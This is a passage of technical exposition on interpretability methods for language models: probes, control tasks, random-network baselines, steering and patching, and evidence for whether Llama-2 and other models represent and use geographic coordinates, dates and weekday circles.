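Principal component analysis uses no labels. It subtracts the average activation ā from each activation aᵢ and finds the direction of length 1 along which the results spread out most:

v₁ = argmax_v Σᵢ ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

The next component does the same among directions at right angles to v₁, and so on. The output is a ranked list of directions, each with the share of the variation it accounts for. For the three texts above, the first component is about (0.56, 0.83) and accounts for 81% of the variation. This direction is almost the same as the grief direction, although the calculation did not use the labels.

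The two agree only because grief was the biggest difference among those texts. In a larger collection, something else may differ more. When Gurnee and Tegmark applied the method to their datasets, the first several components separated types of entity, and recovering location required more components.

Because researchers name a component only after seeing it, they can also be misled by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and some brain regions predicted the emotional content. The paper repeats the test on a BERT model with random weights, and some of the model's components correlate with whether a film review is positive.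 Among 200 meaningless components, about ten would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The paper notes that standard corrections should remove such results. The match between Claude's main emotion axis and human valence ratings is much too strong to be this kind of chance result.

### Similarity matrices

Researchers can also compare the relations between activations instead of using directions. They make a table of the similarity between every pair of activations, often measured as the cosine of the angle between them, which is a · b divided by the product of the two lengths. In the example, the two grief texts have a similarity of 0.74, and the bus text has similarities of −0.24 and −0.83 with them. Researchers then correlate this table with a second table of people's judgements of how alike the same items are. The two systems can have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers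 also use related measures, such as centred kernel alignment, to compare one network with another.

A model that only separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions could still produce a table that correlates highly with a human one. The entries in the table also aren't independent. For 45 emotions there are 990 pairs, but each emotion appears in 44 of them, so a fair significance test has to shuffle the names of the emotions and recompute the correlation many times. The method also doesn't give the researcher a direction to add or remove later.

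### When the probe learns the task

A linear probe on two-number activations has three adjustable numbers: two weights and a constant. Without the ridge penalty, it could fit any labels for the three example texts, even random ones. Real probes are trained on far more examples, but they also have one weight for every number in the activation, which for Llama-2 means thousands per coordinate. Scoring the probe on new examples reveals much of this memorization, but not when the new examples share something with the old ones that the probe can use.

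In language tasks, what they share is often the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Alongside the real task they set a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags at random and kept it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that did well on new sentences must have recognized the words and memorized the tags itself. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

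selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored only slightly higher on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but much higher on the random tags, at 92.8%, so its selectivity was just 4.5. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

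Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to hold a property. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, became the standard reference for these problems. Barez and colleagues cite it for a further problem, which is that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model does not use the property. They also describe a different remedy, by Voita and Titov, which scores a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy, to measure how easily a property can be extracted instead of whether it can be extracted at all.

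*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. That objection seems right, since activations that identify each word clearly make random tags easier to memorize, and selectivity therefore measures the probe and the activations together.

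The idea needs some adjustment for maps. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the coordinates among cities ten times and compared errors:

error reduction = 1 − (error on true coordinates) / (error on shuffled coordinates)

If a probe is off by 600 km with the true coordinates and by 3,000 km with shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.8. But when no city appears in both the training and the test set, memorizing shuffled coordinates can't help on the test. The control then shows little more than how accurate guessing would be, and a probe may still score high by using a coarser shortcut, such as recognizing the country.

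A control works best when it targets the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control. The average margin for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. A similar control for latitude would give every place in a country the same random latitude.

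### Readouts from untrained networks

A readout that works equally well on an untrained network is poor evidence of what training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to read the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT and from 100 copies of BERT with randomized weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did better than chance, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

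A probe can separate "wonderful" from "dreadful" even in an untrained network, because the two words start with different lists of numbers and random layers scramble those lists without erasing the difference. The probe learns from its labels which words are positive. It therefore uses information that is present in the activations but that the network did not learn.

The same paper reports a result for places in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before any layer runs, already gave an R² of about 0.45 for coordinates. When the researchers kept these trained embeddings but randomized all the layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layer the gap was statistically very clear. So the R² for a map in a small model's activations has to exceed a baseline well above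 zero. Pieces of names such as "San" and "burg" probably account for part of that baseline. The baseline still reflects learning, because training produced the embeddings. Their geographic information came from text, but the model did not have to combine words in context to get it.

Untrained networks can also score well on probes outside language. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and found that an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of it on every chemical property. On drug-likeness, the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probe scores did not reflect what it had gained from training.

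Sparse autoencoders, the networks that learn a list of features, have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomized versions of the same models. Another language model then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would respond. In many settings, these predictions scored similarly for trained and random models. But features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

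Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of those features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a feature list directly from a model's weights, without additional training. When a classifier could use 50 features, this list matched a trained autoencoder at three of the four places tested.

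These results don't discredit every readout. *SAEBench* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the real Pythia-1B clearly beat those trained on a random version on most tests with labelled concepts, and that probes on random models usually start from much lower accuracy. How well an untrained network does evidently depends on the task, and sentiment is an easy one because single words reveal it. Researchers therefore have to compare trained and random models for each concept.

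### From readable to used

Even a property that training put in the activations may be a by-product that the rest of the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation in one of three ways while the model runs.

Ablation removes the property. For a direction w, the standard operation is

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves the activation h with a score of zero along w. The previous section did this to Lisbon's north component. Since the same information may lie along several directions, researchers can repeatedly fit a new probe and remove its direction as well, a procedure called amnesic probing when they then measure the effect on the model's task. A loss confined to questions about latitude, which removing a random direction does not cause, shows that the model was relying on what they removed.

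If nothing changes, the conclusion is much weaker. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a network that copies its input X into two units, A and B, and turns its output on if either unit is on. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, although it depends entirely on the pair. The paper notes that real language models also compensate in this way, which researchers call the hydra effect. In the example, switching A on when X is off turns the output on, which reveals the connection. An experiment that both adds and removes a property is therefore more informative than one that only removes it.

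Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

In the three-text example, adding 5 times (0.6, 0.8) moves the bus text from (0, −2) to (3, 2), the average for grief. If the model then continued the bus timetable in a mournful tone, this would show that the direction can cause the model to produce mournful text. It would not show that the direction normally does so, because such a large addition may produce an activation that no ordinary text would.

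Activation patching copies a value from one run into another, which keeps it closer to values that really occur. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about Lisbon and saves the activation h₁, then runs it on the same sentence about Oslo and replaces Oslo's activation h₂, wholly or along one direction. For a direction v of length 1, the replacement is

h′ = h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂) · v) v

A researcher can copy one component of a model's activations from a prompt about Lisbon into a prompt about Oslo. If the model then answers as though Oslo were at Lisbon's latitude, the copied component carries enough information to change that answer. The result applies only to the layer, token and question the researcher chose.

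### Uneven steering

A steering effect is usually an average over many inputs, which can hide large differences between them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed difference vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, using chat versions of Llama-2 and Qwen. They applied each vector at seven strengths, some negative, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as the strength increased. For several of the sets, steering shifted that preference the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

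The multiple-choice format explains part of this. The researchers had balanced the examples so that the target answer was equally often A and B, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. A vector meant to represent a trait can evidently also represent something about the answer format. Emotion vectors averaged over stories would not have this bias, but they could have others, such as reflecting the typical settings of sad stories.

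Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt wordings for producing a steering vector. Vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Vectors from different wordings also frequently pointed in different directions, which makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction for a trait.

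But Tan and colleagues also found that most vectors that worked in the original setting carried over reasonably well to changed prompts, and that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way. Consistent steering is therefore some evidence that the model has a coherent direction for the concept, while erratic steering suggests that it lacks one or that the researcher has found a mixture. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors generalized best where the model already showed the behaviour without steering, so successful steering may partly reflect what the model tended to do anyway.

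### Patches that open an unused route

Patching a direction can also produce an effect through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023, and a small invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for sad texts and 0 for calm ones, but no later layer reads it. The second would make the output sad if it ever rose, but in ordinary text it is always 0. Now take the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. Sad texts score 0.71 on it and calm texts score 0, so it passes as a readout. Copying the sad score into a calm text gives

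(0, 0) + 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0.5, 0.5)

The second number is now 0.5, so the output becomes sad. The direction can be read out and has a causal effect on the output, but the model was not using either number to handle sad texts.

A researcher can check for this by splitting the direction into parts and patching each one separately. In the example, patching the first number alone has no effect, and neither does patching the second, which is the same in both texts. An effect that appears only when the two are combined is suspicious. Ablation provides another check. Removing (0.71, 0.71) from a sad text moves it to (0.5, −0.5), and if the model still treats the text as sad, it probably never depended on that direction. The worry about patching weakens the evidence from a single experiment much more than the evidence from several that agree.

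### Matching methods to the five tests

| Test for a concept | Methods that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe or difference vector scored on unseen examples, with control labels and an untrained network for comparison; principal components, if they match the property |
| General across contexts | The same direction, without refitting, on new prompts, languages or held-out blocks; similarity matrices, if the pattern of relations recurs |
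| Used by the model | Ablation and patching; steering gives weaker support |
| Able to be wrong | Patching or steering on questions that the model gets wrong, to see whether correcting the activation corrects the answer |
| Combinable with other concepts | Novel questions that need two concepts at once, with ablation of one to see whether the other survives |

Most published work on emotion and space focuses on the first three rows. Almost any large disturbance will spoil a right answer, so showing that steering can do so is not enough for the fourth. For combination, a direction computed from single place names or single-emotion stories is of little use in predicting how the model will handle "north" and "east" together, or a character who is both relieved and ashamed.

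## Places and dates recovered from Llama-2

For their 2023 study, Gurnee and Tegmark collected six lists of names with known coordinates or dates. Three lists contained places, one each for the world, the mainland United States and New York City. The other three contained historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. Most places on the world list were towns and cities, and the rest were natural features and structures, such as the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. To exclude places that a model was unlikely to have learned about, Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years.

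Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and saved the activation at the name's last token after every layer. For "Fenway Park", a baseball ground in Boston, the last token is presumably "Park". That word alone doesn't indicate Boston, so any information about Boston in the activation must come from what the model learned about the two words together. Other names included their location. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that it wouldn't end with the state, but the word "Iowa" was still in the input. About a quarter of the world places had a state or province attached in this way.

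They then fitted a ridge regression probe at each layer and scored it on names left out of the fitting. These are the R² values about 60% of the way through the layers:

| Names | Number of names | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b | Llama-2-70b, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
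| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 still allows large errors. It leaves 8.9% of the variance unexplained, so a typical error is about √0.089, or 30%, of the standard deviation of the data. If the latitudes had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a typical error would be about 6 degrees, roughly the difference in latitude between Lisbon and Bordeaux. The control on Pythia-160m in the previous section also suggests that part of the score comes from the tokens in the names.

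The larger models scored higher on every list, with the largest gains on headlines and New York. The New York scores stayed low, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because many of the city's schools, churches and housing projects are obscure. In all three models, R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This fits earlier research finding that a model's early and middle layers retrieve facts about whatever the text has just named.

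The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, could detect patterns that a linear probe's weighted sum would miss. But it did little better than the linear probe on world places, and worse on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can recover them.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also tests different words in front of the names. Asking for the latitude and longitude made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount. Writing the names in capitals lowered them less, probably because it changes how the names break into tokens. For headlines, reading the activation at an added full stop instead of the last word improved the result. The paper seems to fit new probes for each prompt, so these comparisons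 show that probes can still recover the information when the wording changes, but not that it is encoded in the same direction.

### A map made from country labels

A model that represents only which country each place is in could still yield a good map. For example, its activations could consist of three numbers, one each for Norway, Portugal and Kenya, with each number being 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise.

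| City | Activation | True latitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (1, 0, 0) | 59.9 | 61.65 |
| Trondheim | (1, 0, 0) | 63.4 | 61.65 |
| Lisbon | (0, 1, 0) | 38.7 | 39.95 |
| Porto | (0, 1, 0) | 41.2 | 39.95 |
| Nairobi | (0, 0, 1) | −1.3 | −0.70 |
| Kisumu | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | −0.70 |

A probe with the weights (61.65, 39.95, −0.70) gives every city the average latitude of its country. The squared errors add up to about 10, and the squared differences from the overall mean add up to about 4,017, so R² is 1 − 10/4,017, or 0.998. The probe would also do well on a new city, placing Bergen, which is at 60.4, at 61.65.

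But the probe learned that Norway is north of Portugal from the latitudes the researcher supplied, because the activations don't represent it. If those latitudes had put Norway on the equator and Kenya in the Arctic, the probe could have fitted them just as well from the same activations. Testing on new cities can't reveal the problem, because every new city is in a country whose latitude the probe has already learned.

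Gurnee and Tegmark therefore removed whole countries from the probe's training data. In the example, a probe fitted only to Norway and Kenya has no information about what the second number means. If it includes a constant, it will place both Portuguese cities at a latitude of about 30.5, halfway between Norway and Kenya, and it would do the same for cities in Iceland or Chile. If the model itself represents latitude, the probe should estimate the Portuguese cities' latitudes much more accurately.

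They measured the results with proximity error, the share of the probe's predictions that land closer to a place's true position than the prediction for that place does. If the probe puts Lisbon 300 km from where it should be, and 71 of its 1,000 predictions fall within 300 km of the real Lisbon, the proximity error for Lisbon is 0.071. Random guessing gives 0.5. The measure accounts for how crowded a region is, because an error of 500 km matters more on the east coast of the United States than in Siberia.

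For Llama-2-70b, the average proximity error on world places was 0.071 when the probe's training data included other places in the same country, and 0.164 when it didn't, which is much worse but still far better than chance. The probe generally put an unseen country in the right direction relative to other places, but in the wrong absolute position. The smallest model did nearly as well on unseen countries, with an error of 0.170. The larger model's advantage on the full list may therefore come mostly from knowing more about individual places, and less from having a better map.

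Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probes extract features the model has learned, and that the probe memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. It is weak because labels broader than countries could produce the same pattern. Suppose the activations in the example had a fourth number, which is 1 for places in Europe. A lightly penalized probe fitted to Norway and Kenya would use that number to account for part of Norway's latitude, and would place the Portuguese cities at about 41. That is almost exactly right, but only by luck, since nothing in the activations ranks European countries by latitude. A probe could do quite well on held-out countries by using a model's labels for continents, climates and language families, even if the model had no coordinate for latitude.

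The results for time are more convincing. Holding out a whole century of historical figures raised the proximity error only from 0.115 to 0.119, and holding out a decade of songs, films and books raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. A model with only an unrelated label for each century could not have produced these results. One with overlapping labels for periods such as the Renaissance might have, but a large enough set of overlapping periods is hard to distinguish from a timeline. The weakest result was for New York, where holding out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, so little of the map of the city was left.

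In all these tests, places were held out only from the probe's training, and Llama-2 had presumably read about every country. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead withheld places from the model's own additional training. They trained three newer language models to produce location descriptions, taken from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, when given a location. They then asked about parts of each city that the additional training had left out. Models that received coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions they had seen, but in the withheld areas they did worse than models that received each location as a continuous encoding. A likely reason is that 34.0999 and 34.1001 are about 20 metres apart but share few digits, so a model reading them as text has to learn that they are close.

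Before this training, two of the three models scored below a baseline that picked an Airbnb description at random, and the third scored only slightly above it. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models knew little about locations within the two cities. Their conclusion may be too harsh, because the scores measured similarity to real listings, and a randomly chosen listing is at least written like one. But the finding is consistent with the low scores for New York.

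### Cities, lakes and a few components

A single latitude score for all places could also hide separate representations, such as one direction for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes, which a probe could add together. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole types of name out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on them. For Llama-2-70b, this raised the proximity error on world places from 0.113 to 0.147. The error for historical figures stayed at 0.149, but for entertainment it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put the works in roughly the right order, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that its date estimates were off because the songs, films and books in the list come from different periods on average.

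They also worried that each probe had enough weights to memorize much of its training data, so they reduced the activations to their largest principal components and fitted much smaller probes to those. With only a few components, a probe could rank places and dates fairly well, but it needed many more to predict the actual values. This again suggests that the model arranges places and times in some order of its own, and that the probe needs additional weights to convert that order into degrees and years. However, the first components might capture only broad differences, such as continent or historical period, which could be enough to rank places and dates well.

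### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark next looked for signs that the model itself uses these directions. Each neuron has one list of weights for what it responds to in the residual stream and another for what it adds back. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Several of these neurons predicted latitude, longitude or date fairly well on their own, for all the types of name in a list.

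The country-label objection is weaker here because the neurons' weights came only from training the model to predict text. The researchers used a probe to choose the neurons, but they did not fit the weights to any coordinates. But with hundreds of thousands of neurons to search, some would probably resemble the probe at least slightly. A neuron that responds to tropical places would also track latitude fairly well without representing latitude itself.

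The final version of the study includes two experiments that change the neurons' values. In the first, the researchers held one time neuron in Llama-2-7b at a series of fixed values while the model predicted the decade in which a famous song, film and book came out. Changing the value could change the prediction for all three. This is direct evidence that the neuron can influence what the model writes about dates, but as with other forms of steering, it doesn't show that the neuron normally determines the answer.

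In the second experiment, the researchers set individual neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten points in the text where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of these were in passages about climate. The largest effect was on the Köppen code, which denotes a climate type, in an article describing a town's tropical savanna climate. The loss on the correct code rose by 2.1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the code about an eighth of its previous probability. For another space neuron, the affected word was often "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. Setting the time neurons to zero mostly affected the titles of songs and albums, many of them from the early 1990s.

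These examples make sense for neurons that carry information about place and period. But because they are the ten worst cases for each of four neurons, they show what kind of text a neuron can matter for, not how much it matters overall. They also fit the simpler hypothesis, since completing "one of the oldest cities in" with "Europe" requires information about the city's continent, and giving a Köppen code requires information about its climate, but neither task requires its coordinates.

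### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

The abstract of the first version said that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The final version said that they have "basic ingredients of a world model". The change was sensible because the original wording claimed more than a probe can establish, although the maps were no less accurate than before. Gurnee and Tegmark had already acknowledged in the first version that the true extent and structure of the representations remained unclear. They also reported that, in preliminary experiments, the models had trouble answering basic questions about spatial and temporal relations without reasoning in several steps, which made causal tests difficult.

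The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the paper's first version soon after it appeared. He had little doubt about the results, but he argued that correlations with location "aren't causal, semantic models", and that the paper's map placed several North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake no competent person would make. He also noted that researchers had inferred geography from word statistics as early as 2009. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder also argued, more gently, that older and much smaller models had already produced map-like representations, so researchers need to compare Llama-2 with them before crediting it with anything new.

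The cities that the probe places in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem. The probe minimizes squared error, so if the activation for "Cambridge" fits the city in England and the one in Massachusetts equally well, the best prediction is halfway between them, in the ocean. The model may not believe that Cambridge is there. A person who had to mark a single point on a map for "Cambridge", and was penalized more the farther off it was, might sensibly choose the same point.

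Marcus's colleague Ernie Davis proposed a much better test, asking the model for the distance between a city that the map puts in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the model is using the map, its answer should contain the same error. Davis was willing to bet at long odds that it would not. This is the "able to be wrong" test from the second section, and it is a good test if the error comes from the model rather than the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark's neuron experiments show that parts of the model that track place and date can affect its predictions. This answers the objection that the correlations play no role in its output, but it doesn't show that the model calculates distances, directions or routes from a map.

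Philosophers make a more general version of Marcus's complaint. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that correspondences between structures are extremely common. On the accounts he discusses, something counts as a map only if a system exploits the correspondence and the system's success at some task depends on how good the match is. The standard example is cells in a rat's brain that respond to particular locations. On some theories of how rats plan routes, the connections between these cells mirror which places are close together, and the rat uses this to find a short path.

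Williams raises a complication that Davis's test would not settle by itself. The positions of cities in a model could match both their positions on Earth and the pattern of which city names appear together in text. If the model succeeds because it tracks the pattern in the text, the match with the Earth is a side effect. This possibility is hard to exclude because a model's whole task is to predict text.

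### A globe in place of a map

Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees and cannot represent that the two ends meet. Two islands on the equator at 179° east and 179° west are about 220 km apart, but a longitude probe has to give them values that differ by 358 degrees.

A blog post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoids the problem by training a probe to predict a position in three dimensions. On a globe of radius 1, a place with latitude φ and longitude λ has the coordinates

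x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

The two islands then come out at about (−1, 0.02, 0) and (−1, −0.02, 0), which are nearly the same point. The post used Gurnee and Tegmark's places and a later Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and read the activations 70% of the way through the layers. For places left out of the fitting, the predictions were off by an average of 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

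The result would probably have been worse on the full list. The post first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not identify their countries. This is a reasonable way to separate a lack of information about a place from a failure to represent its position, and Gurnee and Tegmark had also complained that unknown names contaminated their data. But it left only places whose countries the model could identify.

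The country-label example applies in three dimensions as well as in one. A probe can assign Norway any three numbers as easily as a latitude, so a model that stored only country labels would appear to contain a flat map, a globe or any other arrangement of countries a researcher tested for. The post's result therefore doesn't show that the model stores a globe rather than a flat map. The post did not hold out whole countries, so its result answers Davis's objection to the straight line but not the objection about labels.

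### Does the model use its coordinates?

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) shows what a clear positive answer might look like, although its model follows taxi routes and does not deal with written descriptions of places. The experimenters chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at intersection X, they subtracted the direction for X from the model's activation and added the direction for another intersection, T. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from T. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections. The edit produced the specific new answer that the map predicts, which is harder to do than simply disrupting the model.

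The evidence for geographic coordinates in language models is much less clear. Two months after Gurnee and Tegmark's study, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to correct or distort the positions represented in two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They gave GPT-Neo the name of a city and had it complete a sentence with the country. Partway through the layers, they changed the city's activation in 80 small steps to make a probe's estimate of the city's coordinates more or less accurate.

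Moving the coordinates closer to the truth raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible accuracy, so better coordinates could not help much. Another possible explanation is that repeated steps in the wrong direction pushed the activation so far from its normal range that almost any answer would have been worse.

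They also tried an experiment closer to the taxi one. They edited the activation for Tokyo until the probe placed it at Buenos Aires, then passed it to a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's final activations. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the classifier's answer was still Japan. The position evidently influenced the scores but did not determine the answer, perhaps because the activation still identified the city as Tokyo in other ways.

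Edits to dates have worked better. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions in Llama-2-13b's activations that varied as closely as possible with the model's own answers to questions such as when a person was born. They then moved activations along these directions, staying within the range that occurs in ordinary use. As they increased the size of the edit, the model gave later and later birth years for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, including 1929, 1957 and 1968.

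The effect was measured by how consistently the answer rose with the size of the edit, where 1 means that it always did. Birth years scored 0.84, but longitude scored only 0.55, perhaps partly because of the jump at 180 degrees. Heights above sea level scored 0.88, even though a probe recovered them poorly, with an R² of 0.43. So how easily one can read a property from a model is not a reliable guide to how easily one can change it.

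The side effects suggest an explanation. Averaged over all the properties tested, edits scored 0.85 on the property they targeted and 0.58 on the others. In the smaller Llama-2-7b, the averages were only 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the models also have directions for large and small numbers in general. Moving along such a direction might raise the model's answers for both a town's altitude and a philosopher's birth year, without the model treating either as a position in space or time.

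Stating a number is also easier than using it. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare two people's years of birth or death, or two places' latitudes. They used only people and places whose dates or latitudes the model had stated correctly when asked directly. With the best prompt, the model was right about 75% of the time on births and deaths, but only 56% on latitudes, where guessing would give 50%.

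A regression on the model's activations recovered each of the three quantities with an R² above 0.8. When the researchers moved the second person's activation along the direction for birth or death years, the model changed its answer much more often than when they moved it in a random direction. For latitude, the difference was small. The count included any change of answer, right or wrong, so even the results for dates are weaker than the one from the taxi model, but they are still decent evidence that this model uses its representation of dates to compare people. Although the model could state a place's latitude and the regression could recover it, the model barely used it to decide which of two places was farther north.

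This makes latitude a weaker case than dates. Part of the reason may be that biographies and histories often compare dates, while few texts compare the latitudes of cities such as Cairo and Jerusalem. A model might do better on questions about climate, travel time or which country to cross, since training would have prepared it for these uses.

A model could in principle handle relations such as "near" without using coordinates. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They took sentences placing a British town a stated number of miles from an unnamed city, and replaced activations with those from a matching sentence that said only "near". The biggest effects came from replacing early-layer activations at the end of the number, such as at "hundred"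 in "two hundred miles", probably because this disrupted the number itself. Replacing activations at "miles" and "from" had weaker and more scattered effects. The results are preliminary and don't identify a single place where the model keeps distances.

A model may also answer questions about relations by storing facts in pairs. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models short prompts stating two relationships, for example that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when the names were random strings of letters. The researchers recombined activations from different prompts and found that the models mostly stored the two links separately and combined them only when a question required it, rather than placing all three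 people in a common system of coordinates in advance.

None of those tasks involved geography, and the relationships came from the prompt instead of the training data. But a model trained on text saying that Oslo is north of Berlin and Berlin is north of Rome could work out in the same way that Oslo is north of Rome. It would get the right answer without using the cities' latitudes, even if a probe could find all three.

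## Weekdays, text positions and object layouts: quantities models compute with

Llama-2 learned where Lisbon is during training, so its map consists of remembered facts. A model has to work out other quantities from the prompt as it reads, such as the day four days after Friday, the number of characters already on a line, or the position of a book to the left of a cup. For these quantities, researchers can study the calculation as well as the representation, and the two do not always match.

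### Weekdays on a circle

A straight line is a poor way to store the days of the week, because it puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. A circle keeps them next to each other. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day d goes at the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

which puts each day about 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. Friday is day 4, at 205.7 degrees, or (−0.90, −0.43). Going forward four days means turning by another 205.7 degrees. The total, 411.4 degrees, is one full turn plus 51.4, and the point there is (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. The rotation handles the end of the week without any extra rule.

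In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a small open model. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features, grouped features that pointed in similar directions, and looked for groups whose shape could not be split into simpler parts. In their view, latitude and longitude would not qualify, because the two are roughly independent. The coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, so a day whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

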